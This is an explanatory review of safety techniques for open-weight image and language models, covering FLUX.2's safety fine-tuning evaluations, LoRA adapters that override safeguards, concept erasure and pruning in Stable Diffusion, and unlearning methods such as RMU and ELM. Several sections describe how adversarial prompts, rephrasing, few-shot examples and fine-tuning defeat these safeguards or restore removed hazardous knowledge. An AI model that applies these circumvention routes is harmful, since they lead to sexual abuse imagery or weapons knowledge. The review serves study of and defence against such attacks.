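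Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with versions of the models saved earlier in training. The five released models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The klein models produced the fewest, possibly because the fine-tuning worked especially well on them, or because smaller models are worse at complicated requests of any kind.

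The reduction also suggests that filtering the training data was not enough, because the earlier checkpoints presumably learned from the same filtered data and still produced violations. The safety of the released models is less clear. Between one in fifty and nearly a quarter of the violations remained.

The published comparison gives each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. The company's chart would look the same whether Hunyuan broke the rules on 60% of the prompts and a FLUX.2 model on 6%, or the rates were 6% and 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one violation from FLUX.2, a user would need 49 attempts in the first case and 498 in the second.

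Black Forest Labs also had a commercial interest in the result and published it itself. The commission gave FLUX.2 a further advantage because the company used Cinder's findings from earlier rounds to guide more fine-tuning, while its rivals had no such help. A model trained in response to one tester's findings will probably do better in that tester's next round than in another tester's. Some rivals could only generate pictures or only edit them, so Cinder tested those models on one task and the rest on both.

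The company does not describe the legal arrangements it made for that part of the evaluation. Other developers would need to know them because the US bans deliberately generating CSAM.

There is also little information on whether the fine-tuning damaged other capabilities. Black Forest Labs argues that making the models safer did not make them perform worse, and points to their high Elo ratings, which are based on which of two pictures people prefer. These ratings show that the finished models are good, but finding out what a model lost would require comparing it before and after the fine-tuning. Komaei Koma and colleagues showed that overall quality scores can miss such losses.

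### A test by a rival

In September 2026, a team at Alibaba, whose Qwen-Image competes with FLUX.2, published a test that Black Forest Labs had not commissioned. *InGuard* (2026) tested one of the 9-billion-weight klein models and four other open-weight models on six sets of prompts, and used an AI model to judge which pictures were pornographic. The team made one of the sets, RevGen, from descriptions of real pictures.

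| Prompt set | FLUX.2 klein 9B Base | Range of the four other models |
|---|---|---|
| RevGen | 30.5% | 47.1–76.9% |
| Six-CD | 11.2% | 17.0–55.3% |
| T2ISafety | 3.0% | 8.9–19.2% |
| I2P | 3.2% | 4.3–16.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.2% | 2.7–25.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 52.8% | 44.8–60.3% |

FLUX.2 had the lowest rate on five of the six sets. This fairly strongly supports the claim that it is harder to misuse than its rivals, since the results come from a competitor with no reason to flatter it. But on most sets the margin was much smaller than tenfold. On RevGen, the next-best model produced only about one and a half times as many pornographic pictures.

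The smaller margin does not refute the company's figure, because the two evaluations measured different things. A nude picture of an imaginary adult counts as pornographic in the Alibaba test but is neither NCII nor CSAM. The test also used only text prompts, whereas the most obvious way to make NCII with an image editor is to upload a photograph of a real person.

Ring-A-Bell is the exception. A program wrote its prompts to defeat older versions of Stable Diffusion, yet more than half still worked on a FLUX.2 model that had been through several rounds of safety fine-tuning. The model evidently kept a considerable ability to produce explicit images, although ordinary prompts elicited them less often. This is consistent with the company's use of the word "suppression".

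### Altered versions

None of these tests altered the weights. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning, but expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models. The lack of a fine-tuning test is the most important gap in the evidence, because the company promotes its base models as ideal for fine-tuning.

Most people who alter an image model use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a matrix of the original weights, $W$, unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it:

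$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The adapter is therefore a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the model. It only has to add a correction that outweighs the developer's safety training, without locating and reversing that training.

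*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models intended to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants analysed more closely, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions that signalled sexual use. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The trend accelerated with the release of the first FLUX model in August 2024.

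These figures predate FLUX.2, and no comparable count for it seems to have been published. The FLUX.2 dev page on Hugging Face lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions, but these totals don't distinguish variants by purpose. Counting variants named after people may also become less informative, because FLUX.2 can copy a person's appearance from uploaded pictures, so an abuser no longer needs to train a separate variant for each target.

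Black Forest Labs relies partly on the sites that host such variants and says their moderation continues to improve, but the record so far is mixed. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors and new regulations. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Hosting sites may soon have better tools, such as the method in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) for detecting image models fine-tuned on CSAM without generating any pictures.

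Black Forest Labs' claim of greater resistance to fine-tuning could still prove right, but the company has not backed it with a test. Kamachee and colleagues cite an unlearning method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit pictures while the model could still learn from harmless ones. An open-weight developer needs both properties, because its customers want to teach the model their own products and styles. But Black Forest Labs has not said that it uses anything similar, and a small amount of fine-tuning undoes most existing methods, as it did data filtering in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues.

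### FLUX 3

On 23 July 2026, Black Forest Labs introduced FLUX 3, which is trained on images, video and audio together. The company announced versions for video, images and robot actions, and one called FLUX 3 Dev (Black Forest Labs, 2026). It released no weights at first but promised open-weight versions later in the year, according to VentureBeat's *black forest labs launches flux 3 capable of generating images*.

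The first of these, FLUX 3 Image Klein, came on 15 October. It has 5.6 billion weights and runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) advertises a base model "built for fine-tuning", with LoRA support from the first day. The announcement focuses on quality, speed and customisation, and the company does not seem to have published an evaluation of this model like the one Cinder carried out for FLUX.2.

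In *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a summary of FLUX 3's training data required by EU law, Black Forest Labs describes its images, video and audio as "safety-filtered" and says it used synthetic data partly for safety research. On illegal content, the company says only generally that it follows the law and best practices, and doesn't say how much it removed.

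FLUX 3 Dev was still unreleased in August, according to IO+'s *FLUX3* (2026), and apparently remained so in early December. The company released its newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, on 3 December through its own online studio and API (menow.fr's *FLUX 3.1 Image veut retoucher un détail sans refaire toute votre photo*).

If FLUX 3 Dev can generate video, its safeguards will matter even more than those of FLUX.2. Kamachee and colleagues examined the disclosures of the developers of ten popular open-weight video models. None reported fine-tuning or unlearning to prevent sexual abuse, or testing how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. The technical report for Alibaba's Wan 2 models contains one sentence on filtering explicit data. Variants of these models made up 62% of the explicit video-model variants that the researchers found on Civitai and in an archive of its models.

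## A pruned Stable Diffusion: smaller size and unwanted abilities

Black Forest Labs' safety training changed how FLUX.2 responds to certain prompts, but it did not make the model smaller. The 32 billion weights of FLUX.2 dev take up 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A company that uses only a few of a general-purpose model's abilities still has to store and run the whole model, which is one argument for removing the abilities it doesn't need. Whether removing an ability reduces the storage and computation required depends on how the developer removes it.

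### What a general model costs for a narrow task

An early comparison, *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), measured 88 models on ten tasks. To answer 1,000 questions about short texts, the most efficient specialised models emitted the equivalent of 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide, and general-purpose language models about 10 grams. The gap was smaller for summaries, where specialised models emitted 4 to 10 grams and general-purpose models 20 to 30. The researchers attributed most of this gap to model size, since the specialised summarisers had at most 600 million weights and the largest general-purpose model had 11 billion.

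Those models are long out of date, but newer measurements show even larger gaps. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, had models sort 200 news items by topic. Llama 3.1 70B used 34.15 watt-hours and got 88% right. The best linear model, a simple statistical method, used 0.0021 watt-hours, about 16,000 times less, and got 83% right. A linear model was the most accurate of all at classifying public objections to nuclear waste sites. On customer reviews it was more than eight percentage points less accurate than the best language models, so the extra energy may be worth it there. The linear models were trained on about 200 labelled examples and the language models were given none, so some training might have made the language models more accurate.

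*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned to classify text matched or beat large ones for a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimated that choosing the smallest adequate model for every task would cut AI's worldwide energy use by 27.8%. The saving ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task, and for image generation the efficient choice used only 18% less energy than the best-rated model.

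A smaller model can also cost more if it fails too often. When an AI agent works through a task of $n$ steps and has to start again after any mistake, the average energy per completed task is roughly

$$E = \frac{n\,e}{r^{n}}$$

where $e$ is the energy per step and $r$ the chance of getting a step right. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, give the example of a small model that is right 95% of the time and a large one that is right 99% of the time but uses ten times the energy per step. Over 20 steps, the small model's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold, and beyond about 56 steps the large model uses less. In their experiments, a model with 1.7 billion weights used almost four times as much energy per completed 100-step task as one with 8 billion.

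Size is an even poorer guide to energy use for image generators. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a 20-fold range in energy per picture. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion weights, used more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 denoising steps instead of 28. Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) saves memory, but *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) found that it often increased energy use, by up to 65%.

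### Why erasing a concept saves nothing

All these studies compare different models. They show that a retailer might save money by choosing a smaller image generator, but not that removing its current generator's ability to draw nudes would save money.

Stable Diffusion's image network uses the same weights for every picture, whether it shows a harbour or a naked person, so an unused ability doesn't increase the energy needed to generate a picture. Erasure methods such as ESD and Unified Concept Editing only change the values of weights, so the edited model needs as much memory and computation as before.

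Pruning does make a network smaller, by deleting parts of it. But developers normally choose those parts so that the model's behaviour changes as little as possible. If $L$ measures the model's error and $R$ is the number of weights the developer can afford, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{pruned}}} \left| L(\theta_{\text{pruned}}) - L(\theta) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta_{\text{pruned}} \rVert_0 \le R$$

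where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the weights that are not zero. Nothing in this formula singles out an unwanted ability for deletion.

### Unwanted styles survive pruning

In *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 smaller and remove unwanted concepts from it. They pruned it with APTP, which produces several smaller networks for prompts of different complexity, and chose one that needed 80% of the original's computation.

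Pruning damages a model, so they retrained it for 20,000 steps on MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. They combined the usual training loss with distillation, in which the original model acts as a teacher and the pruned one as its student:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = L_{\text{diff}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_T - \epsilon_S \rVert^2\right] + 0.1\,L_{\text{feat}}$$

Here $L_{\text{diff}}$ is the usual loss. The second term compares the student's noise estimate $\epsilon_S$ with the teacher's, $\epsilon_T$, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ compares the outputs of their intermediate layers. With distillation, the pruned model recovered faster and reached a better FID. Starting from the pruned weights also worked much better than distilling into a randomly initialized network of the same shape.

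The retrained model could still imitate Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, although the retraining data did not include their styles. On 150 prompts naming these artists, its pictures matched the prompts about as well as the original model's, with a CLIP score of 34.3 compared with 34.4. Shirkavand and colleagues say that unwanted abilities persist particularly when retraining includes distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the original. The retraining captions came from MS-COCO, so the original produced no examples of Van Gogh's style for the pruned model to copy. But the pruned model had kept most of the original network, and matching the original on everyday pictures probably repaired parts that the styles also depend on.

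A developer therefore can't remove a style by leaving it out of the retraining data. The pruned model did, however, produce less explicit content than the original, even before any erasure.

### Why erasing afterwards does damage

The obvious remedy is to restore the pruned model by distillation and then apply an erasure method, but each step can partly undo the effects of the other.

A made-up network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how distillation and erasure can each undo part of what the other achieved. Suppose its pictures are perfect whenever $a + b = 2$, with a quality loss of $(a+b-2)^2$, and the unwanted style disappears when $a = 0$, with an erasure loss of $a^2$. Distillation happens to end at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, where quality is perfect but the style remains. Erasure then moves $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ unchanged, which removes the style but raises the quality loss to 1. Another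 round of distillation increases both weights equally, to 0.5 and 1.5, which restores the quality but brings back part of the style. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ would achieve both aims.

Reversing the order doesn't help either. In one test, the team used ESD to remove nudity from the full model first, then pruned and distilled it. The resulting FID was 39.1, worse than the 32.5 when erasure came last. The team attributes this to the student copying a teacher that erasure had damaged.

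### Erasing and distilling together

Shirkavand and colleagues combined the two stages in a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. Among all the weights that minimise the retraining loss, it looks for those that best remove the concept:

$$\min_{\theta} L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \operatorname{argmin} L_{\text{ft}}$$

$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

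The erasure loss is a familiar one that matches the pruned model's estimate for an unwanted prompt $c$ to the original model's estimate for a harmless prompt $c'$.

Solving this exactly would be very expensive, so the team replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) - \inf_{\vartheta} L_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the model's retraining loss and the lowest loss any weights could achieve. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes losing quality for the sake of erasure more heavily. The team set $\lambda$ to 100.

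To solve the new problem, a program repeats two steps:

1. It takes 20 ordinary distillation steps with a set of weights $\vartheta$, which brings $L_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta)$ closer to its minimum.
2. It holds $\vartheta$ fixed and takes one step with $\theta$ to reduce the penalised loss.

In the second step, $L_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta)$ is a constant, so it can't affect the direction in which $\theta$ moves. If the two sets of weights were separate, the distillation steps would have no effect on the finished model. Shirkavand and colleagues allow $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ to be the same, and they seem to have used the same weights for both in their experiments, since they describe each erasure step as identical to a step of ESD. In practice, the method then seems to alternate between distilling and erasing, which in the network with two weights gradually leads to $a = 0$, $b = 2$.

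The joint method ran for 20,000 steps in total, about 950 of which were erasure steps. The two-stage version with ESD used 20,000 steps for distillation and another 1,000 for erasure, so extra training cannot explain the joint method's better results.

### Results

The team measured how closely the pictures resembled each artist's style with a score called CSD, setting the pruned model before erasure at 100.

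| Model | Style similarity | FID on everyday prompts | CLIP score on everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.9 | 15.1 | 31.6 |
| Pruned and distilled | 100 | 22.2 | 29.4 |
| Same, then ESD | 61.5 | 30.4 | 29.0 |
| Same, then Unified Concept Editing | 65.1 | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Same, then ConceptPrune | 53.2 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| Joint method | 39.0 | 22.2 | 29.2 |

The joint method removed more of the three styles than any two-stage version did, without changing FID from its value before erasure. The paper gives no score for pictures unrelated to the artists, so it is hard to tell how close a score of 39 is to complete removal.

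Pruning caused nearly all the loss of quality compared with the original, raising FID from 15.1 to 22.2, and saved a fifth of the computation. Generating each picture in 20 denoising steps instead of the team's 25 would have saved about as much computation. The paper does not measure the savings in memory or energy.

The joint method removed about as much explicit content as the other methods but did less damage. The table shows how much each method reduced explicit pictures on two sets of adversarial prompts, and how often a third set still produced them.

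| Method | Reduction, MMA-Diffusion | Reduction, Ring-A-Bell | Success of third attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then ESD | 94% | 77% | 63% | 32.5 |
| Distillation, then Unified Concept Editing | 89% | 76% | 68% | 41.6 |
| Distillation, then ConceptPrune | 94% | 98% | 55% | 29.6 |
| Distillation, then AdvUnlearn | – | – | 37% | 36.2 |
| Joint method with ESD | 92% | 94% | 57% | 26.8 |
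| Joint method with AdvUnlearn | – | – | 32% | 26.9 |

Styles may be easier to separate from the model's other abilities because the everyday photographs in MS-COCO hardly require them. Generating photographs of people requires the ability to draw bodies, so distillation may keep restoring part of the ability to generate nudity. Even in the best version, about one in three prompts from the third set still worked. The team did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the concepts back.

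### Deleting the weights behind one concept

ConceptPrune, one of the methods in these tables, deletes weights in order to remove a concept, not to save space. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". For each weight $W_{ij}$ in certain layers, they calculated a score,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert$$

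where $\lVert H_j \rVert$ is the strength of the signal that reaches the weight. They set a weight to zero if its score was among the highest in its row for the Van Gogh prompts and also higher than for the plain ones. The first ten or so of the 50 denoising steps were usually enough to find the right weights. No training was necessary.

To remove a concept, they zeroed less than 3% of the weights in those layers, or about 0.12% of the whole model. Nude pictures generated from the I2P prompts fell from 796 to 47. But one kind of adversarial prompt still succeeded 65% of the time, and erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds.

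Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, deleted far fewer weights. They attached a switch to each weight and trained only the switches, using ESD's loss. After training, the switches turned off about 0.001% of the weights. When attacked with adversarial prompts, the edited model avoided nudity 86% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary ESD. Its FID was slightly better than the original model's.

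Yang and colleagues also tried switching off whole neurons, choosing those whose activity changed most when ESD erased nudity. This resisted attack equally well but raised FID to 17.3, compared with 14.3 for ordinary ESD. They suspect that these neurons also serve other concepts. Their results are compatible with those of Chavhan and colleagues, who use the term "skilled neurons" but zeroed individual weights.

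In a network with a billion weights, 0.12% is 1.2 million and 0.001% is 10,000. Deleting so few saves practically no memory or computation, particularly because they are scattered through the matrices, where ordinary software still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. A concept may well depend on many more weights, but the developer can't delete any that other abilities also need. Saving resources is therefore a weak reason to remove a single unwanted concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, but a stronger reason to remove whole subjects that a user can do without.

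### Removing experts from language models

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it easier to remove large parts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation. Chung and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for any token, used 3.6 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-weight model that uses all its weights. But every expert has to be in memory in case the router selects it. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight, so running it takes two servers with eight processors each.

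Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, removed half the experts. They ran the model on 25 example tasks from one subject and scored each expert $i$ by

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t} \rVert\, s_t$$

where, for each token $t$, $g_{i,t}$ is the share the router gives to the expert, $\lVert e_{i,t} \rVert$ is the size of the expert's output, and $s_t$ measures how much the layer changed the token's representation. They kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer.

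When pruned separately for each subject, the model averaged 66.6 on eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. It fitted on one server instead of two and handled three times as much text on the same hardware. A single model pruned for all the subjects averaged only 61.5, and its finance score fell from 82.1 to 58.0. Keeping only 64 experts saved more memory but reduced the medical score from 92.7 to 26.6, even in the version pruned for medicine.

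Pruning inside the experts also saves memory. *TENP* (2026) halved the experts of a Qwen model this way, which cut its memory use from 33 to 16 gigabytes and made it 47% faster. How much ability is lost varies widely between models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tested six models and found that keeping half the neurons preserved between 44% and 88% of the original performance, while keeping 90% of them preserved nearly all of it.

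These savings depend on using the model only for tasks the developer tested. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) warns that performance drops catastrophically when a pruned model is used in another field, so each new field requires another round of pruning. Even in general use, pruning can harm some abilities more than others. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With one way of ranking the experts, the score in competition mathematics fell only from 77% to 73%, but the score in graduate-level science fell from 64% to 48%. With another, the mathematics score fell to 47%. Memory use fell by about a quarter, but the computation per token did not fall, because the router still chose four experts for each token.

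A user may be able to get some of the saving in size without giving up any subjects. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models could lose about half their experts without falling below their original performance, and that the pattern was similar across subjects. The paper suggests that the surplus experts may be part of the design.

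Dong and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, which is closer to removing a capability. They deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject but not for either of the other two.

| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

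The damage was almost entirely limited to the chosen subject, as a developer would want, but it was modest. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 67% on a difficult competition without its mathematics experts, so most of its mathematical ability must lie in experts also used for other subjects, or in the parts of the network that process every token.

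## Unlearning in language models

Unlike deleting experts, unlearning methods for language models usually keep the whole network and retrain some of its weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned a subject. Much of the research concerns knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Developers could leave such material out of the training data, but *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that this would also remove the material's benign uses. The paper treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution".

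### The WMDP test and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) set the early standard, introducing both a test and an unlearning method. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025). The questions cover harmless knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. Each has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. But a model can score higher without knowing the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right.

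The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted text. Let $z_\theta$ be the list of numbers by which one layer represents a token, $\theta^*$ the original weights and $u$ a random vector that stays fixed. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\left[\lVert z_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[\lVert z_\theta - z_{\theta^*} \rVert^2\right]$$

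The first term pushes every representation of unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, whose distance from zero depends on $c$. The second term keeps the representations of other text where they were.

RMU scored well on the test but soon proved fragile. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) examined RMU and another method and found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Both methods also reduced the models' general abilities.

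### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) object in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that a random vector does not define how the edited model should behave. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), defines which text the model should produce, applying much the same idea as Erased Stable Diffusion to language models.

A language model can serve as a classifier without extra training. If a document follows the sentence "Here is a text about biology", the model gives a textbook chapter on cells a higher probability than it gives a report on share prices. Bayes' rule turns this round. For a text $X$ and two possible prefixes, $c_+$ and $c_-$,

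$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)} \cdot \frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every text, so the first fraction on the right shows which prefix a text fits better. For bioweapons, $c_-$ introduces the writer as an expert and $c_+$ as a novice. ELM uses the original model's probabilities to set a new target for each token $y_t$:

$$P_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto P_{\theta^*}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \left(\frac{P_{\theta^*}(y_t \mid c_+, y_{<t})}{P_{\theta^*}(y_t \mid c_-, y_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

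Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose only two next words are possible, a technical term and a vague one.

| | Technical term | Vague word |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 60% | 40% |
| Expert prefix | 80% | 20% |
| Novice prefix | 40% | 60% |
| Target at $\eta = 1$ | 20% | 80% |
| Target at $\eta = 2$ | 4% | 96% |

The team set $\eta$ to 500, a value at which the technical term would practically vanish. They suspect the adjustment is sometimes too aggressive, because the edited models' text does not always make sense.

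The researchers trained the model to match the target predictions on texts about the unwanted subject (5,000 short passages for biosecurity) and its own original predictions on other texts. Without the second aim, its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, which is about chance level. Smaller models also produced gibberish on the erased subject after the edit, so the researchers added training on fluent continuations that change the topic.

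The edit is a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to four early layers. Fully retraining those layers removed slightly more biology knowledge but reduced the MMLU score to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for the adapter.

### Results on biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A successful edit brings the first two scores down to about 25% and leaves the third unchanged.

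| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
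| Qwen 2.5 32B, ELM | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 |

ELM and RMU did equally well on Zephyr. Gandikota and colleagues used the version of RMU that its developers had tuned and published for Zephyr, but had to choose RMU's settings themselves for Llama. Some of ELM's large advantage on Llama may therefore come from how RMU was tuned.

ELM's text was also more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr, but less fluent on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Fluent text can still be useless. When the team asked the edited Zephyr about an infection that can return after treatment, the reply drifted to Alcoholics Anonymous and debt. A user would notice something was wrong with the model, even without learning anything dangerous from it.

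The team used ELM and 3,000 passages from the novels to try to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B Chat. The share of correct answers about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above chance, and the MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. The share of correct answers about the books was 51.0% after RMU and 58.6% after an earlier method designed specifically to remove Harry Potter knowledge. The questions test knowledge of the stories, not the word-for-word memorisation that Cooper and colleagues measured.

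### How much returns after further training

Small classifiers trained on the edited Zephyr's internal activity picked out right answers barely better than chance, which suggested that the knowledge had been removed. But training the edited model on the original texts about the subject raised its biosecurity score from 29.7% to 42.2%, about a third of the way back to the original 64.4%. The cybersecurity score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%.

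When an unlearned model improves after retraining on the removed subject, the result is hard to interpret, because a model that had never learned the subject would also improve. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and then asking about others that nobody could infer from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining had not supplied the answers, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

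Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the performance from before unlearning by training on unrelated data, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) confirms that harmless fine-tuning tends to bring forgotten content back. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might undo its unlearning by accident.

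*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents an unlearning method that makes models more resistant to relearning than several older methods do, but less resistant than a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

### Models trained without the material

For biosecurity, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could keep them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

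The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. After fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text much as RMU does.

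Filtering barely protected image models in experiments by Creţu and colleagues, where 1,000 pictures were enough to teach a model about children again. The difference is probably that a model that can draw adults already has most of what it needs to draw a child, whereas virology consists of many separate facts that a model has to learn individually. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies such as writing abuse. They found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make a model resistant to fine-tuning.

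They concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, but expect that an attacker would mainly struggle to find good material. Even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Two studies from 2026 compared filtering directly with RMU, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They measured how much training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Before the retraining, RMU had looked much stronger than filtering, so testing the models only with questions would have ranked the two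 methods in the wrong order.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model to get some of them wrong, with one such training step for every 50 ordinary ones. The table shows their results for models with about a billion weights. The first two columns give the increase in loss on correct answers over an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical questions (higher is better) | Biology questions (lower is better) | Tokens needed to undo it |
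|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Word-level filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

None of the methods prevented recovery. Suppression during training multiplied the number of tokens needed for recovery by 20, but the total was still only 2.09 million, or 0.01% of the model's training data. RMU multiplied the number by only about 1.5.

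These token counts are far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues report, mainly, it seems, because the studies defined recovery differently. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by quickly picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning to answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi found that their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions after its loss on the papers had recovered. The ranking of methods within each study is therefore more informative than the token counts themselves.

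### What else the model loses

Accuracy on biology fell in every row of the table because biology overlaps with medicine. ELM and RMU also slightly reduced accuracy on safe subjects close to the ones they erased. An average score such as MMLU hides much of this loss, as FID does for images.

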